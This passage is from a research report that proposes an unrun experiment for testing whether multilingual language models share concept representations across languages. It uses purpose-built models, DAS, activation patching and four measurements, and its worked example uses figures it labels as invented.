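Very few of the multilingual studies first tested their method on a model whose internal organisation the researchers already knew. So when an averaged vector or a learned direction works in a new language, it is hard to tell which accounts would have predicted failure. The design below is original to this report, and nobody has run it, though most of its parts come from published studies. Researchers would first take four measurements on models that were each built to follow one account, then repeat them on ordinary models that learned the same languages.

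### Why a successful intervention is not enough

Several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Inside it they found 85 circuits that compute XOR on their own, and on average 536 consistent ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

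Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. This gives some hope for language models, but nobody has shown that the problem of multiple interpretations disappears in them.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a simple description of a network agrees with the network under corresponding interventions, the agreement may not show where the network represents each variable. This matters here because the separate-subspace account is a claim about where a model represents its concepts.

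DAS finds a variable with a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible function may replace that map, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer gives every input a distinct vector and has, for every output, some vector that produces it. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, sending each pair of inputs to a vector that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

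In their experiments, such maps scored 100% even on untrained language models with random weights. But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names missing from the training sentences, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. These results favour using simple maps and testing them on new words. However, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in language models. A more flexible map could score higher because it finds the variable more accurately, or only because it can fit more things.

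Linear maps can go wrong too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a nonsense rule by which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows it. But DAS can combine a direction that separates men from women with one that makes verbs plural, much as it combined the two numbers in the earlier singular-and-plural example, and the subject's gender then controls the verb. Here both directions can be active in ordinary text, so the problem isn't limited to dormant ones. They report finding such "parasite features" in tests of agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS. (Boguraev and Mahowald, who worked on the DAS study of fifteen languages, are among the authors.)

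### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers can test how far to trust a method by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know. A compiler called Tracr turns short programs into transformers, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of any trained model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 transformers with more realistic weights to follow known circuits. During training, they copied a value from one run into another, in both the circuit and the transformer, and penalised the transformer if the two outputs differed. They also changed the parts of the transformer that had no role in the circuit, and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, those parts could help compute the output undetected.

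Other benchmarks use ordinary language models and score how well a method controls a chosen variable. On one of them, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), DAS scored highest, while sparse features did no better than single neurons. This is a reason to base the proposed test of learned directions on DAS, with a control for parasite features.

Even when the mechanism is known, a score can rank the wrong answer higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size by replacing everything outside each circuit and checking how closely the output still matched the full model's. On a task about completing a range of years, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well scored higher in 4.4% of comparisons when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The test of which circuit was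 better also used values from other prompts, so it may favour that method. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to remove directions by setting them to zero.

### Models built to follow one account

InterpBench contains no multilingual models, so researchers would have to build them. All the models in this proposal have 1.7 billion parameters and learn English, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Russian, Turkish, Chinese and a clone of Spanish. The purpose-built models also receive a label for each token's language during training.

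The first build has separate parameters for each of eight languages, and each of its vectors has one block of numbers per language. The Spanish layers run only on Spanish tokens and write only to the Spanish block. When a Chinese position reads from a Spanish one, a matrix used only for this pair converts the Spanish numbers into Chinese ones. Eight languages need 56 such matrices. In the version with closed links, only the matrix for a token's own language reads from its position. In the version with open links, the matrices for all languages read from every position, and the model adds their results.

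The second build has a common bottleneck. Halfway through the network, each position keeps only 128 numbers and a tag for the language to write next. The tag is the average output vector of that language. All information must pass through the bottleneck, but this doesn't guarantee a common code, because Spanish and Turkish concepts could still occupy different directions in the 128-dimensional space. Researchers would therefore use the training method of Gupta and colleagues. They would replace the numbers for Spanish "gato" with those for Turkish "kedi", both meaning cat, and penalise any change in the output. They would also swap the tags and penalise any change in the concept.

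The third build routes everything through English. Its middle layer must choose one English word for each position, and passes on only that word's output vector and a language tag. Training on translated sentences keeps these words from becoming an arbitrary code. "Tú" and "usted" both become "you" in English, so if the build still chooses correctly between "du" and "Sie" when it translates them into German, the middle layer is passing on more than the English words.

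Researchers must first test every measurement on these builds. They should drop any measurement that gives the same reading on all of them, because it can't decide the question.

### The models under test

The test models are ordinary transformers without language labels. English makes up half of their training text because clones aligned poorly in earlier experiments when no language dominated. The other seven languages share the rest equally. Each Spanish document is randomly assigned to either Spanish or the clone.

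The real languages vary in how typologically close they are to Spanish. Portuguese is the closest, and Turkish and Chinese are far away. Real languages alone can't show why distance matters, because close relatives also share more tokens. The clone separates typological distance from token overlap because it has the grammar of Spanish but none of its tokens.

The experiment would use three versions of the training text: one without translations or mixed-language documents, one with translations into and out of English only, and one with translations between all the real languages. EuroLLM's training suggests that the last two may produce different results. In the first 90% of its training, the parallel text mostly had English on one side, and in the final 10% it linked many languages directly. Körner and colleagues found that word translation then improved, particularly for Polish, Russian,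 Finnish and Estonian. However, the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34% at the same point, so the translations may not be the cause. The proposed versions would change only the parallel text and keep the total amount of text equal. Three training runs for each version would produce nine models.

### Four measurements

In the first measurement, researchers patch the model while it translates a Turkish word into Chinese. They replace the word's vector with another concept's vector, averaged over all 12 ordered pairs of Spanish, Portuguese, German and Russian, so the average includes no vector from an English, Turkish or Chinese word. The score is the share of correct Chinese words divided by the model's normal accuracy on the same concepts.

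In the separate build with closed links, the patch should fail, because only the Turkish block matters at a Turkish position and the patch leaves that block empty. With open links, the patch should work even though the build has no common concepts, so a successful patch does not by itself show that a model has them.

The second measurement tests whether a direction learned in one language works in another. Researchers use DAS to find a direction that controls negation in Spanish, then swap values along it between a Turkish sentence and its negated form while the model translates into Chinese. Swapping is a stricter test than adding a Spanish vector. If the languages have separate copies, a swap changes nothing, but an added vector could still have an effect through open links. The score is the share of Turkish sentences whose meaning flips, divided by the same share for Spanish. To check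 for parasite features, researchers train a direction on a nonsense rule, such as one that makes a sentence negative when its subject is a woman. They also run the whole procedure on an untrained model.

In the third measurement, researchers disrupt the model's English directions while it translates from Turkish into Chinese. To find these directions, they take the output vectors of 2,000 English words and their translations. They keep the directions along which the English vectors vary a lot and the translations' vectors vary very little, plus the direction that separates the average English vector from the translations' vectors. In the middle layers, they overwrite the values along these directions with values recorded while the model translates a different word from Spanish into Russian.

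A more obvious way to find English directions, comparing English text with other text in the middle layers, would fail in the pivot build. The build has already converted all text to English by those layers, so the comparison would find nothing, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the build doesn't depend on English.

The measurement is valid only if the damage at least halves the accuracy of Turkish-to-English translation. If English is the model's default output, translation into English may survive the damage, which would make the measurement unusable. The score's numerator is the loss in Turkish-to-Chinese accuracy minus the loss from damaging an equal number of German directions, and its denominator is the loss in Turkish-to-English accuracy.

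In the fourth measurement, researchers teach the model invented facts in Spanish and ask about them in Turkish, with five possible answers to each question. The facts combine ordinary nouns to avoid unfamiliar names. One such fact is that the emblem of the bakers is a heron. Researchers use only nouns that the model translates correctly in both directions, so it is less likely to fail because it can't read or write the words. The score is the difference in Turkish accuracy between taught and untaught facts, divided by the same difference in Spanish.

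| Measurement | Test items | Main control | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged patch | 400 concept pairs | Average over unrelated concepts | 70% or more | 30% or less |
| Learned direction | 400 sentence pairs with new words | Nonsense rule | 50% or more | 20% or less |
| Damage to English | 1,000 words | German directions | 50% or more | 15% or less |
| New facts | 1,000 taught facts | 1,000 untaught facts | 50% or more | 20% or less |

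With 400 items, the 95% margin on a percentage is at most about 5 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. The study by Boguraev and colleagues used 100 test pairs, which would leave a margin of 10 points. The 50% threshold for a learned direction is the value that two directions at an angle of 45° would give. The other thresholds are judgements, and researchers should revise them if the builds fall on the wrong side of them, but only before looking at the test models. They should also choose the layers using separate items.

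A result counts only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the threshold in all three training runs, and any other result is undecided. All three runs must meet this standard because adding test items can't make up for differences between runs.

### What each account predicts

An asterisk marks an outcome that at least one other account also predicts.

| Measurement | Interlingua | Pivot | Separate subspaces | Surface |
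|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged patch, Turkish to Chinese | High* | High* | Low* with closed links, high* with open ones | Low* |
| Direction, Spanish to Portuguese | High* | High* | Low | High* |
| Direction, Spanish to clone | High* | High* | Low* | Low* if tokens matter, high* if grammar does |
| Direction, Spanish to Turkish | High* | High* | Low* | Low* |
| Damage to English | Low* | High | Low* | Low* |
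| New facts, Spanish to Turkish | High* | High* | Low* or high* | Low* |

Only two of the predicted results are unique to one account. Heavy damage to Turkish-to-Chinese translation points to a pivot, and a Spanish direction that fails even in Portuguese points to separate copies. The interlingua account makes no unique prediction, so the experiment can support it only by ruling out the other accounts. The results for the new facts can't rule out separate copies, because the copies may be linked.

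### A worked example

Suppose the builds behave as planned and the three models without parallel text all give results close to these invented figures:

| Measurement | Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged patch | 51% correct, 62% in normal translation | 82% | 74–90% |
| Direction in Portuguese | 80% flipped, 92% in Spanish | 87% | 83–91% |
| Direction in the clone | 68% flipped, 92% in Spanish | 74% | 69–79% |
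| Direction in Turkish | 54% flipped, 92% in Spanish | 59% | 53–64% |
| Damage to English | Loss of 8 points, 3 with German directions, 52 into English | 10% | 5–14% |
| New facts | 27% correct, 80% in Spanish, 20% if untaught | 12% | 7–16% |

The intervals don't include any uncertainty in the comparison figures. For the damage to English, they are also based on the assumption that the English and German removals lead to different outcomes for 150 of the 1,000 words. The nonsense rule flips 6% of the Turkish sentences.

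The averaged patch scores high, which rules out closed links but not open ones. The Spanish direction works in Turkish, which rules out both versions of separate copies. The surface account also fails, since Turkish shares neither grammar nor much vocabulary with Spanish. The direction works in the clone too, so shared tokens aren't necessary, but its lower score in Turkish means shared grammar may still help.

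The score for damaging English is (8 − 3) / 52, or about 10%, so the model doesn't depend on a strict pivot. If damaging English had instead cut Turkish-to-Chinese accuracy from 60% to 20%, the score would be (40 − 3) / 52, or about 71%, which would suggest a pivot.

The new facts don't fit the interlingua account. Their score is (27 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 12%, although the model can translate every noun involved. This model would encode concepts in a common form but store what it learns about them in a form that can't be used to answer questions in Turkish. The interlingua account's claim that languages share a code for concepts would still hold, but its claim that later computation uses that code would fail for newly taught facts. The second claim might still hold for facts from pretraining.

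### What the design would leave open

Each build follows a single account, but a trained model may well be a mixture, with concepts shared across languages for nouns and separate ones for politeness or aspect. A fifth arrangement could also produce the same six readings. The work on non-uniqueness suggests taking this possibility seriously, and passing more tests makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. The design also can't detect the looser kind of pivot, because it doesn't test concepts that have no English word.

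Methods that work on the builds may also fail on ordinary models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for Tracr. Training the builds on real text only partly reduces the problem, because their architecture imposes a tidy structure that ordinary training doesn't.

The largest gap is between models of 1.7 billion parameters and frontier models, which are far larger and get much more training after pretraining. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks, and it is unclear even whether larger models share more or less across languages. The larger model shared more in the Claude 3.5 Haiku comparison and less in the tiny BERT experiments. Boguraev and colleagues, whose largest model had only 3.4 billion parameters, found no significant overall effect of size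 on transfer, but typological distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three of nine positions.

Repeating the design with models of 400 million and 7 billion parameters would at least show a trend across model sizes. Researchers could then take the first three measurements on much larger models with public weights, although they couldn't control the training text or add a clone from the start. Only the developer of a closed frontier model could run these tests on it, because they require changing the model's internal activations.
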